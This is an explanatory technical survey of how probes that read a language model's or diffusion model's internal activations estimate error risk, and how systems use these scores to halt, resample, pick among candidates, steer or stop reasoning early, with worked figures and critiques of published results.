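# Using a model's internal error probes to stop, resample or steer its output

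## What an internal error probe is and how it can act on generation

An internal error probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a neural network while the network produces text, an image or a video, and estimates the chance that the output is wrong or will turn out wrong. Early work used such probes only to detect false statements. Because the estimate is available before the output is finished, a system can also use it to stop, start over, produce several versions and keep one, or change the network's computation.

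*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, was asked for an evidence-based way to manage mania after childbirth. Its answer ended with a list of references, including a 2018 review of postpartum bipolar disorder by Sharma and Khan, with journal, volume and page numbers. A second model with web search found other articles by Sharma and Khan on similar topics, but not this one. The probe scored each fragment of text as it appeared, and its score rose from the authors' names onward, before the model had written the journal or the page numbers. A system monitoring that score could have intervened halfway through the reference.

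Open models often invent references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked 108,000 references that nine open models wrote from memory. Even the best model got every field right in only about one reference in ten. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

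### How the models generate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network reads the prompt and everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one to add to the text, and the network runs again. This loop never revises earlier tokens, even when a likely opening turns out to be hard to finish truthfully. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example "Pluto is the smallest". This opening is likely because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true sentences now begin that way. An early version of GPT-4 finished it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is one of the largest.

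A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to compute the probabilities for the next token. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, which researchers call an activation or hidden state. Llama 2 7B, one of the models Azaria and Mitchell used, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries, so a 500-token answer produces 16,000 lists. A probe typically reads lists from one layer.

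Output confidence, the probability the model assigns to the tokens it produces, is easier to obtain than a probe's output because it needs no access to activations. For whole sentences, however, it depends on length and wording as well as truth. OPT-6.7b assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability several hundred thousand times higher than that of a longer, true sentence on water being essential. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads the same model's activations, gave the false sentence a 3% chance of being true and the true one a 90% chance.

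Diffusion image generators instead start with random noise and remove it over many steps, often a few dozen. At each step, the network uses the current noisy picture and the text prompt to estimate which part of the picture is noise, and the sampler subtracts some of it. Large shapes form early and details form later. The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise, and *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) describes how the same prompt can consistently produce good or bad images depending only on the seed. Video generators of this type denoise a whole sequence of frames in the same way. Detectors can read the internal states of these networks too, and many use the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each region of the picture responds to each word of the prompt. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that when the finished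 image lacks an object or distorts it, the map for that object's word is already scattered in the early steps.

### Building the probe

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, ran them through two open models and trained a small neural network on the activations. They always tested it on a topic absent from its training. It averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b outright, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing. Later that year CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, read the activations while the model was writing its response, and scored each token with a formula that much later work shares:

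p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The score depends on h only through w·h, so it rises fastest when h moves along w, which makes w the error direction.

Training the probe means finding w and b, and most of the work is in getting the labels. Obeso and colleagues prompted models for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each of these items as supported or not, and each token in an item got that item's label. They stored each token's activation at a layer about 95% of the way through the model and fitted w and b so that the predicted probabilities matched the labels as closely as possible. They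 tested the probe on new prompts, including medical questions from a dataset not used in training. The labels used for both training and testing are rough. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a trial with planted errors, the labelling caught 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the items left intact.

Running the probe takes almost no computation, just one dot product between two lists of numbers per token. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* reports results competitive with methods that draw many samples, using up to 100 times less computation, on models of up to 405 billion parameters. The main limitation is that people who can use a model only through a company's interface cannot see its activations, and nearly all the published evidence comes from models with open weights. Some probes also come with low-rank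 adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers beneath the probe. These usually improve detection, but they change the text the model writes unless the system runs them in a separate pass.

The choice of token to probe matters as much as the choice of layer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared token positions across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. They found the signal concentrated in the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the question reached 0.76, one on the last token of the response 0.71, and one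 on the answer token 0.85. On mathematics the three figures were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92.

A system can act before the model writes anything only by probing the end of the question, where the signal is weaker. The signal is stronger at the answer, but Orgad and colleagues needed another language model to find the answer token in the finished response. Probes that score every token, such as Obeso and colleagues' probe, avoid this search by taking the highest score in a stretch of text.

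Tests on unseen questions vary in strictness, and probes do worse on the stricter ones. When Orgad and colleagues moved a probe from one dataset to another, it usually still beat guessing but rarely beat output confidence alone. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that call on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Chen and colleagues split their references by topic and found AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 when a probe was tested on the kind of field it had trained on, such as author names. On any other field of the same references, the AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing, so a probe meant to detect fake authors needs examples of fake authors in its training data.

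### From a score to a decision

Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for the best measure based on the model's outputs. But on short trivia answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.92, slightly below the 0.94 of a simple measure of output confidence.

An AUROC summarises how well a probe's scores rank outputs, but a system also needs a threshold, a score above which it intervenes. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. When the threshold is set so that the probe with an AUROC of 0.87 wrongly flags 10% of the genuine items, it catches about 65% of the fabricated ones. If an answer contains twenty genuine names and dates, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88%, so a system that stops at the first alarm would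 cut off most long, correct answers.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set the alarm threshold by counting whole responses. They choose a budget, such as 5%, for the share of sound responses that may raise any alarm, find the lowest threshold that stays within it on a validation set, and keep that threshold fixed for the test. Their case study is the repetition loop, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. AUROC is a poor guide here because it ignores when the alarm comes. A rule based only on response length scores almost perfectly, since every looping response reaches the limit, but it fires too late to help. On one of the three models, probes at every layer had AUROCs above 0.96, yet the share of tokens they flagged just before the loop differed sevenfold between the best and worst layers. At the 5% budget, the first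 alarm typically came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on two models, and after it had begun on the third.

Factual errors leave less time to intervene. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports a risk score that crosses its threshold about 1.2 tokens from the start of a factual error. Even at that speed, the system has to delete text as well as stop if the alarm comes after the first wrong token. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) argues that researchers should measure detection delay directly, at a fixed false-alarm rate, because if a flag comes ten tokens late, the false claim has already reached the reader.

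A probe's scores can also rank outputs well but be poor estimates of probability. A probe is calibrated if, among outputs it scores at 0.8, about 80% are wrong. Azaria and Mitchell found poor calibration when they tested their classifier, which estimates the chance that a sentence is true, on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b instead of their prepared ones. It classified about 70% of them as true, when under half were. Using layer 28 activations and a cut-off of 0.5, it was right 64% of the time. They then kept the same classifier but used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, near 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

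How much a probe's calibration matters depends on the action. A stop rule needs one well-placed threshold. Picking the best of several answers to the same question requires the probe to rank those answers correctly, but it doesn't require a threshold. A high AUROC pooled across questions does not guarantee a correct ranking within each question, because a probe can achieve it by distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

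### What a system can do with the score

The simplest use of a probe is to stop the model. For a language agent, a model that works through a task in many actions such as searches or code edits, this means aborting a run that looks likely to fail and skipping its remaining steps. In question answering, the system can decline to answer. Obeso and colleagues halt the model as soon as any token's score passes the threshold and return an answer such as "I don't know".

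The system can restart generation instead of stopping, either from the beginning or from the point where the probe flagged an error. Azaria and Mitchell suggested deleting a statement that the classifier marks as false and generating another, with lower probabilities for the deleted words so that the model does not repeat the statement. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, prompt the model again only at the reasoning steps their probe flags. NVIDIA's *UniProbe*, a detector for models that describe pictures, rejects single tokens and has the model sample new ones. For image generators, *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a detector that uses early cross-attention maps to predict when an image will not match the prompt, early enough to abandon it and try another seed.

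A system can also use best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the best score. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to select one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, but the gains were very uneven. On trivia questions, the probe added little when Mistral-7b-instruct already answered mostly correctly. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model usually gave one wrong answer and only sometimes the right one, or alternated between the two. They explicitly presented the experiment as a way to diagnose what the activations contain, not as a way to fix errors, but it is the result that makes using the score to guide generation look worthwhile.

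All of these actions read activations without changing them, so every output that reaches the user is either a refusal or one the unmodified model could have produced. The probe only has to score wrong outputs higher than right ones often enough, regardless of why its score correlates with errors.

Guidance and activation steering rely on a stronger assumption than stopping or resampling does, namely that a change which improves the probe's score also improves the output. In guidance, an image sampler computes at every step how small changes to the half-finished picture would change the score, then nudges the picture towards a better one. This changes the network's activations at the next step. Activation steering edits the activations directly during generation by adding a vector, such as one pointing against the error direction. Training a probe does not ensure that the assumption holds.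 It finds a direction that separates right from wrong outputs, whether or not the later layers use that direction to form the answer. For example, lowering the error score on the Sharma and Khan reference would not by itself produce a real reference.

Experiments so far have had mixed results. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that its probes detect errors, but steering with them has no measurable effect. Chen and colleagues intervened on selected single neurons instead of a probe's direction. Suppressing those neurons made references more accurate, while suppressing random neurons did not.

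## What a high error score means

A probe can give an output a high error score for three reasons. The output may be wrong, the question may be one that this model usually gets wrong, or the model's uncertainty may be high, with probability spread over several answers, one of which may be right. These conditions often occur together, but they call for different actions.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.01. A probe trained to estimate the chance that an answer is right gave "Volvo Buses" 0.47, "Volvo" 0.08 and each of the four wrong answers less than 0.07. The probe therefore rated every answer more likely wrong than right, and a system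 that declines in such cases would not answer. But the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so a system that picks the highest-scoring answer would get the question right.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe that detects hard questions but cannot tell right from wrong answers to the same question can look very accurate. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time, and a probe detects only which half a question belongs to. A random wrong answer then has a 90% chance of coming from the hard half, and a random right answer has a 90% chance of coming from the easy half. The probe scores the wrong answer higher in 81% of such pairs, the same in 18% and lower in 1%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90.

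This probe helps the system decide which requests to decline. If the system refuses the hard half, its coverage (the share of requests it answers) falls to 50%, but its accuracy on the requests it answers rises from 50% to 90%. The probe can't help the system choose between two attempts at the same question, because it gives both the same score.

A probe that runs before the first token can only score the question, since no answer exists yet. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, define what it should predict as the model's error rate on that question:

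p*(x) = Σ p(a|x) · [a is wrong]

The sum runs over all possible answers a to the prompt x. Here p(a|x) is the chance that the model gives answer a, and the bracket is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Earlier probes of this kind usually learned from one answer per question, which the model produced by always choosing the most likely token. That answer can be correct even when most of the probability is on wrong answers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sampled ten answers per question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong. This raised the AUROC in thirteen of fifteen combinations of model and dataset and left it unchanged in the other two. The largest gains were around 0.05 to 0.08.

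### Probes compared with output confidence

If a probe mostly registers that the model is unsure, output confidence should detect errors about as well. *Detection Without Correction* compares the two on seven open models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA. It records activations at position zero, after the model has read the prompt but before it has written anything, and at the next four positions. It trains a linear probe at each position and measures confidence as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, adjusted for length.

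| Model | Parameters | Best probe (AUROC) | Output confidence (AUROC) | Probe at position zero (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
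| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

Output confidence scored higher than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though the probe's figure is the best of five positions. The paper reports the size of the gap inconsistently. For Pythia-6.9B, it is 0.157 in the abstract but 0.101 going by the two scores in the results table. For Qwen2.5-7B, it is 0.087 in the text and 0.081 in the table. The table is more reliable because its gaps follow from the scores printed beside them. However, its accuracy figures match a pool of 552 questions, which includes 52 much easier ones, rather than the 500 trivia questions alone. If the AUROCs come from the same pool, both methods are partly detecting the difference between easy and hard questions.

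The paper argues that the probe's real advantage is that it works before the model has written anything. At position zero, the probes on the five larger models had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66, which is weak but better than guessing. The paper also reports that in some of the larger models the signal is strongest at this point and then fades. In Pythia-1.4B the AUROC fell from 0.663 at position zero to 0.580 four tokens later (p = 0.012), and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.630 to 0.601 (p = 0.038). In Pythia-6.9B it did not change. With seven models tested, the Holm correction for multiple comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.007. Neither result meets this threshold, although the paper states that the Pythia-1.4B result does.

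The model's probabilities for the first token of its answer are available as early as the activations at position zero, so probes are not the only early signal. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used these probabilities as their confidence measure for Llama-3-8B and made them more informative by telling the model to answer in one word. On Mintaka, a set of factual questions, this instruction raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.65 to 0.72, while a probe reached 0.77. When they removed yes-or-no questions and tested on subjects absent from the training data, confidence reached 0.76 and the probe 0.73.

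Other comparisons favour probes. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's best probe, which sees only the question, beat a measure of the spread of token probabilities over the finished answer in thirteen of their fifteen combinations. For Llama-2-7B, that measure was barely better than guessing. One likely reason the comparisons differ is that wording affects the confidence of whole sentences but matters little in a one-word answer. This fits Obeso and colleagues' results, where confidence fell well behind their probe only on long answers. Beating a confidence measure is informative only if the measure is good, because a probe that beats a poor one may still be detecting only uncertainty.

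### A steering test without a single correction

*Detection Without Correction* gets its title from a second experiment. For each model, the authors took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, which gives a direction closely related to the error direction. They added a multiple of this difference to the activation at position zero, in the layer where the probe worked best, and let the model write its answer. They tried six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

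The authors suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that one edit at one layer and one position may be the wrong kind of intervention. The edit may also not have worked as intended. If the authors steered every wrong answer at every strength, they made more than 15,000 attempts, and any edit that noticeably changes a model's answers should correct a few by chance. The reported 0% correction rate is even stranger in a variant where the model sampled its tokens at random, because asking again without steering would correct some answers.

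The paper does not report how many answers changed, or how many right answers became wrong. Those counts would show whether the edit did nothing, wrecked the text, or changed the answers without improving them. Without them, the experiment is weak evidence that steering cannot correct errors.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

A high error score can also reflect how the test was built. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, with Llama-3.3-70B as the main model. In four of the datasets, the prompt already contains a correct answer and an invented one, and the model does not write its own. The activations therefore carry information about the wording of both answers. If invented answers tend to be worded differently from correct ones, a probe can learn that difference.

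To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the words of the answers, without using the model. On HaluEval, a popular dataset whose invented answers come from ChatGPT, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.98. Their own probe, DRIFT, which reads how activations change between four of the upper layers, scored 0.96 on the same data. When they had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT fell to 0.62. Some of that drop may have another cause, since a model's own mistakes could be harder to detect than ones ChatGPT was asked to invent. But a score of 0.96 on the original dataset is clearly weak evidence of how the probe would perform in use.

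Probes did better on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as a dataset of freely written answers. DRIFT and a simple version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier both scored 0.91, compared with 0.56 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Wording may account for part of the 0.91, because word comparison scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the paper's main results table. That contradicts the paper's claim that word comparison is no better than guessing on freely written answers, which is its reason for presenting the probes' result as a genuine signal from inside the model.

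The paper's table shows one method scoring 0.78 on RAGTruth, where the model answers from supplied documents and human experts mark the errors. That method measures how much the activations vary across ten sampled answers. The paper's most pessimistic claim, that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, is therefore incorrect. However, the probes that did well on HaluBench were no better than guessing on RAGTruth.

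### Controls that separate the explanations

The most direct control compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. Gekhman and colleagues took pairs of one right and one wrong answer to each question, and scored a method by the share of pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models. They trained their probe for this task on similar pairs, mostly from questions the model could answer. The probe ranked answers better than token probabilities did, and better than asking the model whether each answer was true. Its score was higher for all three models on all four types of question, by an average of 40% over the best alternative. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

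Probes trained on one answer per question are often worse at telling correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 across maths problems but a much smaller separation between attempts at the same problem. Choosing attempts with the probe worked about as well as choosing at random.

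*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports both kinds of test on one 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through its layers four times. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on artificial logic questions, and Kirin excluded attempts that had already stated an answer by then. On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.52 for token confidence. Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new questions and added facts about each question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of logical steps it required. The probe and this baseline both scored 0.68.

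The probe seems to detect more than difficulty, though that result alone doesn't show it. When Kirin compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. The advantage came almost entirely from pairs in which the wrong attempt reached its answer sooner, so the probe seems to detect signs that the model is answering too quickly. The same comparison on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, gave 53%, which is compatible with guessing.

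A narrower control removes one possible explanation for a probe's score at a time. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) trained a probe on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve a programming task. The probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on 444 tasks, while prompt length alone gave 0.66. Di Cicco then used linear regression to predict each of the activation's 2,560 entries from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what was left. The AUROC fell only to 0.84, which rules out prompt length as the main explanation. The probe could still be detecting difficulty in general, because the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco had only one attempt per task, so could not compare attempts at the same task.

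Another control is to give the text to a classifier that has no access to the probed model. Seo and colleagues gave only the questions to a language model of 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many of the answers. A classifier built on that model's output predicted Llama-3-8B's errors with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. This worked because Llama's accuracy varied by subject and type of question. A probe's AUROC of 0.80 on such data may therefore have little to do with the model's internal state.

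Text classifiers can also use the text of the attempt itself. In Kirin's experiment, a classifier that used only word frequencies in the same 48 tokens ranked the correct attempt higher in 75% of pairs, about as often as the probe did. The probe's signal was about the attempt and not just the question, but a system could have obtained it from the text alone.

Testing a probe on new subjects removes shortcuts that researchers did not anticipate. On ParaRel, another set of factual questions, Seo and colleagues' probe fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when the test questions came from subjects absent from its training. The classifier that saw only the questions fell further, from 0.83 to 0.58. Much of the probe's original 0.89 therefore came from recognizing subjects Llama is bad at. But its lead over the question-only classifier roughly doubled, from 0.06 to about 0.13, which suggests that the probe also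 detects something specific to the model.

Moving a probe to a different dataset is harder still. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of six datasets and tested every version on HaluBench. The version trained on HaluBench itself scored 0.80, the version trained on HaluEval scored 0.73, and the version trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 0.59. The other three scored below 0.35, which means they usually gave a right answer a higher error score than a wrong one.

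## Stopping a text answer or declining to give it

The simplest way to act on an error probe is to add a check to the loop that writes the text:

1. The model writes a token.
2. The probe reads that token's activation and computes an error score.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the model goes on to the next token.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the system halts the model, discards the text and returns a fixed reply such as "I don't know".

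This rule only withholds answers and can't correct them, so its value depends on how many wrong answers it withholds for each right one.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 60 of them are right. The probe flags 80% of the 40 wrong answers, which is 32, and 20% of the 60 right ones, which is 12. The system withholds these 44 answers and returns the other 56, of which 48 are right. Accuracy on the answers it gives rises from 60% to 85.7%, and coverage falls from 100% to 56%. Withholding the flagged answers is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 12/32, or 0.375, times as much harm as a right answer does good.

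The result also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If the model is right with probability a, and the probe flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, then:

accuracy on answers given = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)]

With the same probe, a model that is right only 28% of the time would reach 61% accuracy by answering 37% of the questions.

### Halting on a fabricated name or date

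Obeso and colleagues, whose probe flagged the invented Sharma and Khan reference, ran this loop on five open models. For the training text, they started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on specialist topics, notable people, research literature and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the names, dates and citations. When it found too little information to judge one, they counted it as fabricated, so a true but obscure detail can be labelled as an error.

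Giving every token in a fabricated item the same label has a drawback. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Their training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) · (token loss) + ω · (item loss)

The token loss compares every token's score with its label. The item loss compares only the highest score in each item with the item's label, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag a fabricated item, while every token in a genuine item must score low. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each item.

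The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The second column shows the best of three measures that use only the model's outputs, and the last column adds the low-rank adapters.

| Test set | Best output measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
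| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The TriviaQA scores are inflated because the test kept only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times. The MATH scores are more surprising because the probe never trained on mathematics. Probes with adapters also detected fabrications in other models' text almost as well as in their own model's, usually within 0.02 to 0.04. This suggests that much of the signal comes from the text and not from the state of the model that wrote it.

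Adapters can make the model's answers worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model rated the altered model's answers better than the original's in only 36% of comparisons. Adding a penalty for departing from the original's token probabilities raised this to 53%, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.89. Obeso and colleagues used probes trained with this penalty in the halting test.

The test used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The models declined some questions even without a probe. At a threshold of 1, where the rule never stops an answer, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. Lowering the threshold raised accuracy and reduced coverage. The table compares no halting with a threshold of 0.5. Its last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and coverage figures.

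| Model | Accuracy on attempted questions | Coverage | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% → 48.8% | 10.1% → 2.2% | 86% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9% → 50.4% | 76.1% → 19.1% | 83% | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 18.6% → 37.6% | 29.5% → 7.6% | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.1% → 23.2% | 59.8% → 9.2% | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.5% → 11.3% | 79.4% → 11.2% | 87% | 71% |

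The probes removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, about the same share as in the worked example, but they also removed 46% to 71% of the right ones, compared with 20% in the example. For every 1,000 questions, halting reduced Llama-3.3-70B's right answers from 212 to 96 and its wrong answers from 549 to 95. Halting is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. But if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, declining every question would be better still, because only about half of the remaining answers are right. A lower threshold would help in that case, but the model would answer even fewer questions. Obeso and colleagues consider the trade-off impractical for real use. They also did not repeat the halting test with output confidence in place of the probe, so the test does not show how much of the gain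 requires access to activations.

### Why long answers set off more false alarms

Halting at the first token above the threshold is the same as applying the threshold to the highest score in the whole answer. If each genuine name or date has a chance f of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others, an answer with n of them triggers at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

At f = 10%, this gives 88% for twenty genuine items, as in the earlier example, and 65% for ten. To keep the chance at 10%, f must fall to about 1% for ten items or 0.5% for twenty. A threshold that strict would also catch fewer fabrications. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in the same answers, which would make the problem milder than the formula suggests, but SimpleQA's answers are too short to measure by how much.

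A false alarm also does more harm in a long answer, because the system discards everything around the flagged item. One remedy is to set the threshold by the share of whole answers that raise an alarm, as De Negri and colleagues did for repetition loops. Another is to have the model correct or retract the flagged claim, as in *Features as Rewards* (2026).

The highest token score can still rank answers well. *RAGognizer* (2026) used it to score whole responses to questions, and a probe like Obeso and colleagues' did well, outperforming the paper's own detector in two cases. But AUROC does not measure how the false-alarm rate changes with answer length.

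### Declining before the first token

Some questions have no good answer because nobody knows it or because the supplied text omits a necessary fact. A system can decline these before the model writes anything. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They subtracted the model's highest raw score for any token that opens a refusal such as "I don't know" from its highest raw score for any other token. A positive difference indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. On average, the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

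They then trained a small network on activations from the components that most influence this difference, typically about 5% of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. Its decisions to answer or decline were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own difference, and it wrongly declined answerable questions 2.5 times less often. The labels record whether a question has an answer, not whether the model knows it, so a confident wrong answer to an answerable question counts as a correct decision to answer.

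Waiting for part of the answer gives the probe more text to use, but this can improve detection only slightly. In *DRIFT* (2026), a detector for Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions had an AUROC only 0.049 higher with the full answer than with the first 5%.

### Thresholds with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction uses data to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate no higher than a chosen level. It needs a probe that gives each possible label a probability, and calibration examples that the probe was not trained on. Each example's score is one minus the probe's probability for its true label. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the method lists every label that scores at or below the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label is equally likely to take any of the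 100 places in the ranking, so the list includes it at least 90% of the time. The system acts only when the list contains a single label.

This guarantee applies across all cases, including those in which the list holds several labels and the system does nothing, so fewer than 90% of the system's actions may be right. If the system acts in 20% of cases, for example, all of the permitted errors (10% of cases) could be among them, and half of its actions would be wrong.

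In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's passing predictions on a validation set are right. If no threshold achieves that, the system never acts. This rule targets the right quantity, the accuracy of the predictions the system acts on, but it loses the formal guarantee, which the paper still claims for its probes. If only ten validation predictions pass a threshold, a probe with a true accuracy of 70% has a 15% chance of getting nine or more of them right, and trying many thresholds makes such luck more likely.

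The probe predicts which answer the model will eventually give, whether that answer is right or wrong. One question asks whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or resorb it. Llama-3.1-8B normally writes an explanation before it chooses. The probe reads the activation of the prompt's last token at layer 18 of 32 and predicts the choice. If the probe's confidence is high enough, the system returns that choice without having the model write anything.

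On 27 classification datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment and fact verification, this cut the computation needed for generation by 65% on average. Accuracy rose slightly on average, and the largest loss was 1.34 percentage points. Accuracy could rise because the probe tended to mispredict the model's choice on questions the model would have got wrong anyway. When the probe and threshold came from other datasets for the same task, the average reduction grew to 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

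The same method can predict that the model will decline. The probe was confident on 15% to 83% of prompts, depending on the dataset, and its predictions matched the model's behaviour more than 90% of the time. But when Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, the probes did little better than guessing. Miftakhova and Zaytsev had more success predicting errors from the prompt, perhaps because they trained on the error rate over ten samples rather than a single outcome. Ashok and May's result still shows that a probe can predict a model's answer from the prompt without being able to predict whether that answer is correct.

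### Stopping because the answer is already right

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often keep checking the right answer after they reach it. A system can use a probe to stop the reasoning once the error score is low enough and return the current answer.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to stop a model's reasoning early. They split each chain of thought into chunks that end in an intermediate answer, had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark each answer as right or wrong, and trained a small network to predict that mark from the activation of the chunk's last token. On the MATH problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 88.6% accurate without early stopping. Stopping at the first answer with a predicted chance of at least 85% of being right used 24% fewer tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy. A 90% cut-off used 19% fewer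 tokens with no loss of accuracy. An 80% cut-off gave 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that used a similar number of tokens but always stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers.

Zhang and colleagues let the model finish each chain and cut it afterwards, so they did not measure savings in a running system. The probe was also less well calibrated on harder problems. After training on MATH, its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.03 on MATH problems and 0.28 on problems from AIME, a much harder competition.

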